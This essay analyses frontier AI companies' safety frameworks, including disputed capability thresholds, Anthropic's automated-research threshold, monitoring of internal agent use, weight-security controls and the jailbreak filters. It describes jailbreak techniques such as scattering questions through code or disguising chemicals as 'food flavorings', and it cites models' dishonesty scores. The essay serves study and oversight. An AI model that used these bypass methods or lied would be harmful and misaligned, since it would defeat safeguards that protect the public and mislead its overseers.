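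An estimate of risk also takes account of attackers and safeguards. Suppose a company guesses that 100 people a year would try to use its model in an attack, that the model would turn one in a hundred of these attempts from a failure into a success, and that its filters would miss one attempt in ten. It should then expect one extra successful attack every ten years. A more optimistic team could halve all three guesses and get one every eighty years. Outsiders could check the arithmetic, but they couldn't show that any single guess was unreasonable. The estimate also gives no early warning unless it covers models the company hasn't built yet.

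A threshold based on forecasts can trigger action earliest, before the company trains the dangerous model. But a company that wants to continue can assume slower progress, and only people who can see its unreleased models and research plans can judge the forecast before the model arrives.

### Three disputed thresholds

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, chose a number. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, it published a full framework in August 2025, six months after the deadline it had accepted at Seoul. Under that framework, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%.

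xAI's reply was that the limit didn't apply, because it had designed the model for coding. This isn't absurd, since people rarely ask a coding tool for the kind of statement that an honesty test examines. Gallagher, who writes as a critic for the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, answers that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on their own, as coding models often do. The timing also counts against xAI. The coding model must have been almost ready when the company published the limit, and it could have written the exception into the text then.

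xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but only a dishonesty rate of 49% would fall just below the limit.) A model one point inside the limit is hardly safer than a model one point outside it. The score also can't show whether xAI made the model more honest in general or only on this test.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that it rated as reaching its "High" threshold for cybersecurity. Critics said that under OpenAI's framework this rating also required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the safeguards associated with the rating, but on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

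OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguous, that it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods, and that it had no robust way to evaluate that ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the text wasn't ambiguous, and as Gallagher points out, no independent body existed to settle the matter before the launch. OpenAI may be right about what its drafters intended, but its reading makes the safeguards depend on a second ability, and a company without a good test for that ability can keep reporting that it hasn't found it. A default rule would close this gap, for example by treating a model as autonomous until the company can show otherwise.

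The dispute over Google's framework was about whether an update required new evaluations. Google had committed to run them whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, it released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. Google later said that it had also run additional safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

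A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. That is plausible, though a reasoning mode can also score higher when the same model spends longer on each question. The score came from abstract puzzles, which don't measure danger, so the jump didn't show that Deep Think was riskier. But Google's commitment, as quoted, depended on performance, and a score 2.7 times the old one looks like a material increase.

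All three companies argued about the terms attached to the measurement but did not dispute the measurement itself. Drafters can settle many of these terms in advance by listing any exempt models, naming the safeguards for each rating, and requiring testing for updates that raise a listed score by more than a set amount.

### The grey zone

Wording a threshold more carefully won't help when the evidence is unclear. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that its model posed a low risk of helping people produce chemical or biological weapons. In February 2026 Holden Karnofsky, who had joined the company full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its policy, wrote that it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Its work on the question had included a well-funded randomised controlled trial, whose results were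 not yet public.

A company is in a grey zone when it can show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous. A model that fails simple questions about pathogens is little help to an attacker. One that answers them well might be a great help, but making a weapon also takes materials and laboratory skill, which a written test doesn't measure. As models improve, the old evidence of safety can therefore stop applying long before anyone has good evidence of danger.

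Anthropic's policy at the time allowed ordinary safeguards only if a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so the company could act without proving that the model was dangerous. If the policy had required that proof, the company might have spent those nine months without the stronger safeguards.

The grey zone also makes it hard for one threshold both to trigger safeguards and to prompt government action, as the earliest frameworks intended. METR's 2023 proposal allowed a company to continue scaling because of its rivals, but only if it openly acknowledged that doing so was no longer safe. Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea, came to think it had been a mistake to expect a single threshold to serve both purposes. It had to come early enough to keep companies from imposing serious risk, but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments to act. For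 biological weapons, those two points were at least nine months apart. A framework may therefore need one threshold for adding safeguards and a later one for issuing a public warning.

### Pressure to deny a crossing

In May 2025 Anthropic had safeguards it could put in place, but Karnofsky worried more about the higher thresholds in the old policy. People at the company generally understood that crossing those thresholds would require it to protect its models from theft by state-backed attackers. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much.

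Finding that a model had crossed one of those thresholds would therefore have amounted to deciding to stop. This created what Karnofsky, quoted by Gallagher, called "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities".

The grey zone makes it cheap to give in to this pressure. In the earlier example, keeping the promise cost the company $400m, and a breach cost it $501m in fines and lost trust if outsiders noticed. Outsiders will seldom notice a doubtful finding that a model is below the threshold, because the evidence fits either answer. If they notice 5% of the time, such a finding costs the company about $25m on average. The company can reach these findings without anyone lying, as long as the people who read the results give the model the benefit of the doubt each time.

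Karnofsky's account is testimony that this pressure existed, but not evidence that it led to a wrong finding, since he did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls under it. He was also explaining why his employer had dropped a commitment that it found burdensome. A reader could accept his whole account and still conclude the opposite, that the company should have kept the consequence and let someone else judge the evidence.

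That might only have moved the pressure elsewhere. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors and computing suppliers behind billion-dollar training runs wouldn't tolerate commitments that interfere with returns. A company that can't influence the finding can still rewrite the promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

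### Ways to relieve the pressure

If a company must take a precaution whenever it can't rule out danger, uncertainty counts in favour of the precaution. But the company still has to decide how small a chance of danger counts as ruled out. In the earlier example, the precaution costs $400m and prevents $900m of harm if the model is dangerous and $100m if it isn't, so it is worth taking once the chance of danger exceeds 37.5%. If it prevented $10bn of harm in the dangerous case, the threshold would fall to about 3%. A company should therefore accept many false alarms when a dangerous model would cause a catastrophe.

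As models improve, a company can rule out fewer capabilities, and eventually such a rule applies to every model. Anthropic was close to this point in February 2026 with its AI R&D-4 threshold, roughly the ability to do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold but said that confidently ruling out this capability was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

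Crossing the AI R&D-4 threshold would have obliged Anthropic to identify the most pressing risks from a misaligned model and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic did not concede that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, but it published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It therefore did much of what a crossing would have required. This was probably easier because a report is far less of a burden than a delay.

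Another remedy is to leave a safety margin. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing in a training run with the efficiency of the algorithms. The company ran a full set of tests each time effective compute grew fourfold, so a model that needed six times as much to reach the threshold should still have been below it at the next tests.

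A buffer like this only works if the company can tell how far away the danger is. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence anyway. It replaced the sixfold figure with a requirement for informal estimates of how further scaling would affect the results.

An early threshold can also turn out to be unnecessary. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and keep itself running without human help. In 2024 the company decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, called only for more tests and faster preparation, not ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic said it had chosen the original threshold partly to have one in place while it learned more about the threats. The change may well have been right, but critics can reasonably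 ask whether the company will also relax other thresholds that prove inconvenient.

Outsiders could make the finding instead, but so far they have mostly commented on findings the company has already made. METR (2026) reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and how the company had framed the questions. It also thought the argument did not account for a substantial speed-up at an earlier stage of automation.

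These are serious objections, but METR had no power to replace the finding with its own. Under the July 2026 policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final judgement on a risk assessment. A reviewer can embarrass them by criticising a doubtful finding, which makes outsiders more likely to notice it. If a critical review raised that chance from 5% to 90% in the earlier example, the average cost of such a finding would rise from $25m to $451m, more than the cost of the delay.

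Anthropic's main remedy in 2026 was to soften the consequence of crossing the threshold. In its February rewrite, it dropped its commitment to delay development and deployment as needed to meet its own safety standards. Karnofsky expected the company to find it easier to be honest about risk once an unwelcome conclusion no longer triggered a drastic, self-imposed penalty. The arithmetic partly supports him. If crossing the threshold cost the company only $20m, it would have no reason to avoid that cost by making a doubtful finding that cost $25m. But the public would then get an honest finding and a $20m precaution instead of the $400m precaution originally promised.

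### The AI research threshold of November 2026

Within nine months of the rewrite, Anthropic found that it had met the threshold for automated AI research. Such research could make every other danger arrive sooner, including biological weapons and models that act against their developers.

Under the July 2026 policy, Anthropic can meet this threshold in two ways. The first is for its models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" that AI capabilities are improving twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and also twice as fast as the fastest progress it had seen over at least three generations of models before AI gave such help. The second route also requires that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and that the trend will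 likely lead to even faster acceleration.

Doubling the pace of progress means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, the yearly gain would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

Anthropic revised this definition repeatedly. The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of 2018 to 2024 progress into one year. Some readers couldn't tell whether this meant faster progress or more productive researchers, and in April the company clarified that it meant faster progress.

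The difference is large. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which finding better algorithms depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. In this model, labour has to become four times as productive to double the pace of discovery without more computing power. Doubling researchers' productivity would make discovery only about 1.4 times as fast. Under the productivity reading, Anthropic would have met the threshold much earlier.

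In July Anthropic also said it would not count the threshold as met if AI was making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been but the overall pace was steady or slowing. It reasoned that a steady pace might just continue, whereas the threshold is supposed to mark the start of runaway improvement. It admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

By then Anthropic was already close to the threshold. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the company sounded less confident in a private version of the report. Its central estimate there was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

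METR read the private version and calculated that one of its indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

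METR then made its own estimate. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad index of AI capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers were included, the figure fell to 1.4.

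Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though a true multiple of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, which matters because extra computing power alone would not meet the definition.

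We can't tell from these numbers whether the true factor is above two. A company would therefore have to act if its rule required action unless it could rule out a doubling, but not if the rule required proof of a doubling first. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, read the published findings and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

Outsiders could do little to check. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) observes that someone looking only at released models can argue that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration became clear once METR added unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information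 that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable concern for this subject in particular, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word.

Anthropic announced its finding that it had met the threshold in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares versions of the filing. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ..." and explicitly not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

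One day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the safety documentation it publishes with a model) that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The statements are compatible, because the system card covers one model and the S-1 covers where the company expects its research to go. But a rate of progress describes a series of models, so it is odd to ask whether any single model has doubled it.

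Counting expected acceleration gave Anthropic an earlier warning. Zinner points out that by the time a benchmark reveals faster progress, the research behind it has already happened. But nobody outside the company can assess the finding, because Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and its forecasts for future models were among the material that METR could not publish. Anthropic used a forecast to concede that the threshold had been crossed, even though forecasts are easy to argue away and its observations did not force the admission. This is what one would expect, on Karnofsky's argument, from a company that has softened the consequence of crossing. However, it is only one case, and a company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose such a risk.

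The finding obliges Anthropic to do fairly little that it hadn't already planned. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says that Anthropic must pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap at this threshold. These include ambitious research on security and systematic checks for misalignment. Anthropic must also keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or other AI systems. It must build an internal team that finds more ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April.

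The policy also contains much stronger recommendations for the whole industry, such as making a convincing case that even a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by stealing or misusing a model. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own. It must delay development or deployment only in certain situations that depend on its competitors.

Even some of the lesser duties may not apply yet. The policy requires a full outside review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that an outside safety researcher would need to assess the risk. It defines a highly capable model as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. Since the November finding is based on future models, the company could argue that it has no such model yet. In the 10 November filing, it said it was still "evaluating the implications" of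 having met the threshold.

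## Choosing a precaution the company can carry out

When a model crosses a threshold, a commitment improves safety only if the company can do what it promised. Anthropic had filters against weapons questions ready when it needed them in May 2025, but it never came close to having the security that its old policy implied for later, more dangerous models. Part of the difference was technical, but staff could also see how to get the filters working and couldn't see how to reach that level of security.

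### How a public target gets work done

Most precautions need work from people who have other things to do. To add a filter to a model, for example, researchers have to train the filter, and engineers have to build it into every product and reduce its running cost. Someone has to respond to customers whose harmless questions it blocks and decide who should be exempt. Outside companies that sell access to the model have to run the same filter. Karnofsky described roughly these tasks at Anthropic, where the people involved had different managers and different ideas about what was dangerous.

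A project that needs several teams to finish their parts on time can fail even if nobody opposes it. If six teams each have an 80% chance of finishing on time, and those chances are independent, the chance that all six do is only 26%. Raising each team's chance to 95% increases that to 74%.

A public target raises those chances in fairly ordinary ways. It gives every team the same deadline, so an engineer who needs help can point to it instead of having to argue that the work matters. A named officer hears about decisions that might endanger the target and can take them to the company's leaders. The company also publishes a report listing the safeguards it relies on, and anyone who wants to weaken one has to explain the change in the next edition. Karnofsky said colleagues often raised this requirement when they discussed exemptions or changes to the filters.

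None of this requires a legally binding promise. A manager who delays the work faces an annoyed boss and a worse performance review, even if the company as a whole would lose little by missing the target. The penalty falls on the person deciding, as Obstfeld thought it should. But it works best against neglect, because a chief executive who wants to abandon the target can order everyone to stop, and the same chain of managers will carry out that order.

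### The ASL-3 filters

Anthropic's policy required safeguards that would make its models "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" their knowledge of weapons. The main difficulty was the jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that a model answers what it would otherwise refuse. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in a subject. It matters more than a single leaked answer because, according to Anthropic, an amateur would need dozens of answers over weeks or months and couldn't tell which were wrong. When Anthropic made the commitment, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak.

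In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the company's solution and noted that they had done the work under its Responsible Scaling Policy. They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, had a model generate example conversations about them, and trained two filters on the examples. One filter reads the user's request. The other scores the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway.

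Researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype model guarded by filters, offering up to $15,000 to anyone who could get it to answer ten forbidden questions. After an estimated 4,720 hours of attempts, nobody had got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused many harmless requests. A later version, which was not the one these people attacked, was much more practical. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, it refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the filters.

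The same gap appears in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which the company published when it activated the safeguards. In a public challenge, 339 people got past the filters on the first question, but only four got through all eight, and each of them needed at least 33 hours. Anthropic said the filters it was deploying might be weaker than the ones in the challenge, because they were smaller and tuned to raise fewer false alarms. Its automated tests suggested otherwise, although they used old attacks, which are an easier test than new ones. The new filters stopped 98.3% of a set of previously successful attacks, compared with 93.1% for an older system that had survived thousands of hours of human attack.

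The target was also less strict than the word "robust" suggests. Anthropic interpreted the word as requiring significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, and acknowledged that stricter readings were possible. It expected an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, which is up to 73 days a year. Readers of the original policy might have hoped for better, but this was a large improvement over having one available every day.

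The filters then got much cheaper. They add a smaller share to the cost of running a larger model, and a commenter on *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* estimated that they added about 4%, or plausibly 10%, to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduced the cost further and fixed two weaknesses. Attackers had been scattering a forbidden question through a piece of computer code, or telling the model to disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemicals "food flavorings". A filter that sees only the answer can't recognise this, so the new one reads the answer together with the request. To save money, the system first checks the model's internal activity with a detector that needs very little compute, and passes only about 5.5% of traffic to the full filter.

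The new system needs 3.5% of the computing that the previous filters needed. If the previous filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, as the 2025 version did, the new system adds less than 1%. It refused about one production request in 2,000, including any that deserved refusal, compared with roughly one in 260 for the 2025 version. In 1,736 hours of attacks, testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, with a lot of effort and automated tools. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, government testers had also beaten earlier filters, and one of their attacks led the company to rethink the design.

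This is close to the best result a forcing function can produce. Karnofsky believed Anthropic would not have reached this level of robustness without something very similar to its policy, though he was unsure that it deserved all the effort. The work also made the promise easier to keep in the future, and so less tempting to break.

### Blocking too much, and missing a route

According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions redirected to a less capable model, Opus 5. Building a more precise filter first would have delayed general access by weeks or months. In August 2026 Anthropic released a better filter that cut these redirections by about 85%, although Fable 5 still wouldn't help with professional work in fields such as virology.

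The manager with unfinished filters could have done this too. A crude safeguard that blocks too much may be ready on launch day when a good one isn't. The company can then launch on time, but students and biologists will have legitimate questions blocked until the better filter is ready. That is probably better than launching with filters that let dangerous material through. It only works when the dangerous subject is a small part of what customers pay for. A company that blocked almost all programming questions wouldn't have much of a product left.

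The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a larger problem, which Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with the company's models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging, so no reviewer saw what the filters would have caught.

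Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts, and staff read 92 of them. They found no clearly concerning misuse. But the company conceded that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors that supplied the contractors. That might have been easier than beating the filters, which took skilled people thirty hours or more.

The public target did little to prevent this mistake, though it can't have caused it, since the policy called for consistent protection. Hundreds of people were earning bounties for attacking the filters, but Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk in its February risk report, according to The Next Web. Staff had a good measure of how hard the filters were to beat, but apparently no comparable measure of where they were running.

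### A mixed result on security

The other half of ASL-3 was protecting the model's weights from theft. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists some of the more than 100 new controls. One requires a second person to approve any employee's access to the weights. The most unusual limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which relies on the weights being very large. With invented numbers, a one-terabyte copy that takes under two minutes at 10 gigabytes a second would take more than eleven days at one megabyte a second, giving security staff time to notice.

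Anthropic called its limits preliminary and did not claim to have reached that point. But it said that imposing them had forced it to find out how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect intruders.

The standard's requirements were less clear. Karnofsky recalled that people at the company disagreed about whether it covered technically skilled employees with authorised access to the weights. He considered the stricter reading unrealistic in the time available. On 14 May 2025, eight days before activating the safeguards, Anthropic amended a footnote to settle the question. The footnote had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, which it defined as people who have access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process the weights.

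The standard therefore stopped covering the employees best placed to steal a model. Anthropic described the revision as minor, which was true for staff who had always read the standard narrowly, but for anyone who had relied on the stricter reading, the company met its target by lowering it a week before the deadline. Karnofsky thought that Anthropic would probably have met the narrower standard even without its most distinctive new control, the limits on outbound data.

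He also worried that the focus on weights had drawn effort away from duller work that would have protected the company against more kinds of attack. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of success by copying files over the network and a 20% chance by stealing a laptop, and picks the better route. A team that spends a year cutting the network risk to 1% hasn't reduced the danger, because the attacker can still steal a laptop and succeed 20% of the time. Cutting the laptop risk to 5% instead would have reduced the danger by three-quarters. But if the company has publicly promised to secure the network, the team will work on that, and outsiders will see that the company kept its promise.

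### Targets out of reach

The levels above ASL-3 failed as targets for a different reason. Karnofsky saw no way to protect the weights from states in time without something close to a pause. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article by a freelance journalist, criticised the company for releasing Claude Opus 4 without meeting an earlier commitment about ASL-4.

A report on securing model weights by RAND, an American research institute, supports at least part of Karnofsky's view. The report sets out five levels of security, the fifth of which is meant to withstand the most capable states. RAND judged that level impossible at the time and thought a company would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. GovAI notes that in Anthropic's 2026 policy, even RAND's fourth level became a recommendation for the whole industry.

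Karnofsky said that when people turned to ASL-4, the urgency of the ASL-3 work was gone. They could attempt long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or make ordinary improvements and hope the requirement wouldn't take effect soon.

Suppose a team loses K if it misses a target, and extra work raises its chance of success from q₀ to q₁. The team then gains K(q₁ − q₀) on average from the extra work. For a hard but feasible target, the chance might rise from 30% to 80%, a gain of 0.5K. For a nearly impossible one, it might rise from zero to 1%, a gain of 0.01K. Even if the loss from missing the second target were ten times as large, the team would gain only a fifth as much from trying. Extra work on a very easy target also gains the team little, because its chance of success may already be 95%.

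Karnofsky similarly came to think that a good target should be ambitious, achievable and "robustly beneficial", meaning that it will still be worth hitting even if the people who wrote it turn out to be wrong about the future. The jailbreak target was ambitious and achievable, but he had doubts about whether it was robustly beneficial, because it might have been better to make models fairly robust on many subjects than very robust on a few.

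The obvious objection is that a target chosen because the company can reach it is no longer a measure of what safety requires. If a model needs protection from states but the company can protect it only from criminals, the danger from states remains even when the company meets its target. When the company missed a standard under the old policy, everyone could see that it shouldn't yet be building the model, but a missed goal under the new approach shows only that a project is late.

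Karnofsky's answer was to keep two lists, one of what the whole industry would have to do to make AI safe and one of what Anthropic planned to do. This is more honest than pretending the lists are the same, but it leaves nobody responsible for the industry list. A company could partly fix this by stating, for each new model, which industry recommendations apply to it and which of those the company hasn't met.

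Whether a precaution is achievable also depends on what a company is prepared to give up. RAND's top level may have been out of reach whatever the company gave up, but someone who thinks Anthropic should have paused will not accept the need for a pause as a reason to drop the higher ASLs. Achievability is also hard to judge in advance. In 2023, when universal jailbreaks were common, a cautious drafter might well have removed the target that later worked best.

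### Promising resources instead

A company that doesn't know which safeguard it will need can promise money, staff or computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured, over four years.

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that its share of computing power had never come close to 20%.

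The wording would have made a breach hard to prove even if the team had continued. "Secured to date" fixed the amount at its mid-2023 level. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be about 2% of the total two years later. The pledge also set no minimum for any one year, so the company could keep saying that most of the computing was still to come. Outsiders had no figures to check, and the team had to request the promised computing power from people who wanted to use it for something else.

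Anthropic made a smaller promise of this kind in its ASL-3 standard. It expected 5 to 10% of employees to work on security, and in May 2025 it reported 5.2%. That figure included "security-adjacent" roles, so the company had some room to reach the minimum by relabelling people. Still, the percentage had a clear denominator, and Anthropic published the result. A better pledge of computing power would state a minimum share for each year, have an auditor confirm it, and let the safety team use it without asking permission.

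A promise of resources also doesn't guarantee results, because a team can use its full 20% on research that leads nowhere without anyone breaking the promise.

### Whether the Frontier Safety Roadmap forces work

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, introduced with the February 2026 rewrite, tests whether public goals still lead a company to do the work when missing them doesn't delay a model. Anthropic (2026) logs and dates every change to the goals, and *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026) preserves the original wording of those the company has finished or dropped. The table shows the five February goals that were no longer on the list by 19 October.

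| Goal | First target date | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Start ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April; a later deadline slipped by four and a half months |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Counted as met on 8 July |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution, its statement of intended principles | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired |
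| Build an internal method that finds jailbreaks as well as bounty hunters do | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October |

The jailbreak goal is the best evidence in the Roadmap's favour. Anthropic said at the start that it was only moderately confident of success, and it named a test. Its automated system attacked three generations of biological weapons filters with eight questions each, and the results were compared with the best human entry. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other, taking a day or two each time, while the bounty programmes had taken weeks or months. Anthropic ran and judged the comparison itself, but generous scoring is unlikely to explain such a lopsided result.

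Anthropic did worse on its goal for Claude's constitution, which was worded much more vaguely. It had said it would "thoroughly" try to break its own arguments that its models were well behaved, but admitted in October that it had done this less extensively than it intended. It had also begun checking samples of training data against the constitution, but stopped doing so routinely because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed, which seems a sensible reason. Retiring the whole goal 18 days after its deadline is harder to defend, because Anthropic hadn't finished looking for flaws in its own safety case.

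In the security projects, effort moved in the other direction from 2025. In May, ten days before a deadline for studying what extreme security would cost, Anthropic postponed it to September so that staff could fix many smaller weaknesses across the company, the dull work that Karnofsky thought ASL-3 had crowded out. A rigid promise would have kept them on the study. The company also doubted in May that isolated computer networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes, though without much of the physical security it had planned, and expected to run some of its systems for answering users in isolated environments soon. Exploring a target that seemed infeasible may therefore have helped the company make progress towards part of it.

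Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought nothing in the Roadmap was likely to bind the company in any important way, because it already cared about safety and would mostly do what it believed was right. Karnofsky replied that the old policy had worked mainly because everyone knew the leadership had publicly backed a goal, rather than through the threat of a pause, and that the Roadmap keeps that public commitment. So far, the record on organising work fits Karnofsky's account better. But that record covers only eight months, and a company that picks goals it expects to meet will meet many of them anyway.

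Some goals are also almost impossible to miss. One commits Anthropic to publishing a proposal by 15 January 2027 on how governments could control the pace of AI development, or explaining why it decided not to. The data retention goal had a similar second step, which Anthropic met by announcing that it would set no new goal because other internal processes would advance the work well enough.

Events can also force a company to do safety work. One of the Roadmap's open goals, due on 1 January 2027, is the AI-monitored record of development work tied to the automated research threshold. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company extended monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents after a series of incidents, so if the goal is met, the Roadmap won't be the only reason. The deadline falls less than two months after Anthropic said it had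 met that threshold, which makes the record much more important. If the record isn't ready, the company can move the date, explain why in the log, and keep training models.

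## Allowing for what rivals do

Anthropic could build its weapons filters without help from its competitors, but the benefit of a long delay depends on whether rivals slow down too. If they do, everyone gains time for safety work. If they don't, the careful company loses ground and the public may face much the same danger from someone else's model. Whoever drafts a promise to delay therefore has to decide whether it should hold regardless of what rivals do.

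### Reluctant and eager rivals

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose between being careful and going fast. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B is careful | B goes fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A goes fast | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each company does better by going fast whatever the other does, but both would rather be careful together than fast together. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If A promises unconditionally to be careful and B believes it, B goes fast and gets 4, while A gets 0, which is worse than if it had promised nothing.

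A does better by promising to be careful only if B is. B then gets 3 if it is careful and 1 if it goes fast, because A will do the same. So B is careful, and both companies get 3. For this to work, A must see what B is doing, and B must trust A not to go fast anyway. A could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by cheating, so it must lose more than 1 for breaking its promise.

A's information doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose A notices with probability q when B goes fast, and wrongly accuses B with probability f when B is careful. Going fast gives B 4 − 3q on average, and being careful gives it 3 − 3f, so B is careful as long as q − f is more than a third. An inspector who catches half of all violations and raises a false alarm one time in ten is good enough, since q − f is then 0.4.

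If two of the numbers change, so that B gets 2 when both are careful and 3 when both go fast, B prefers that both go fast. It might think the danger is exaggerated, or expect to win the race. Under A's conditional promise, B gets 2 by being careful and 3 by going fast, so it goes fast. If A's promise were unconditional, B would go fast and get 4. No promise about A's own conduct can make B careful, so A goes fast too and gets 1.

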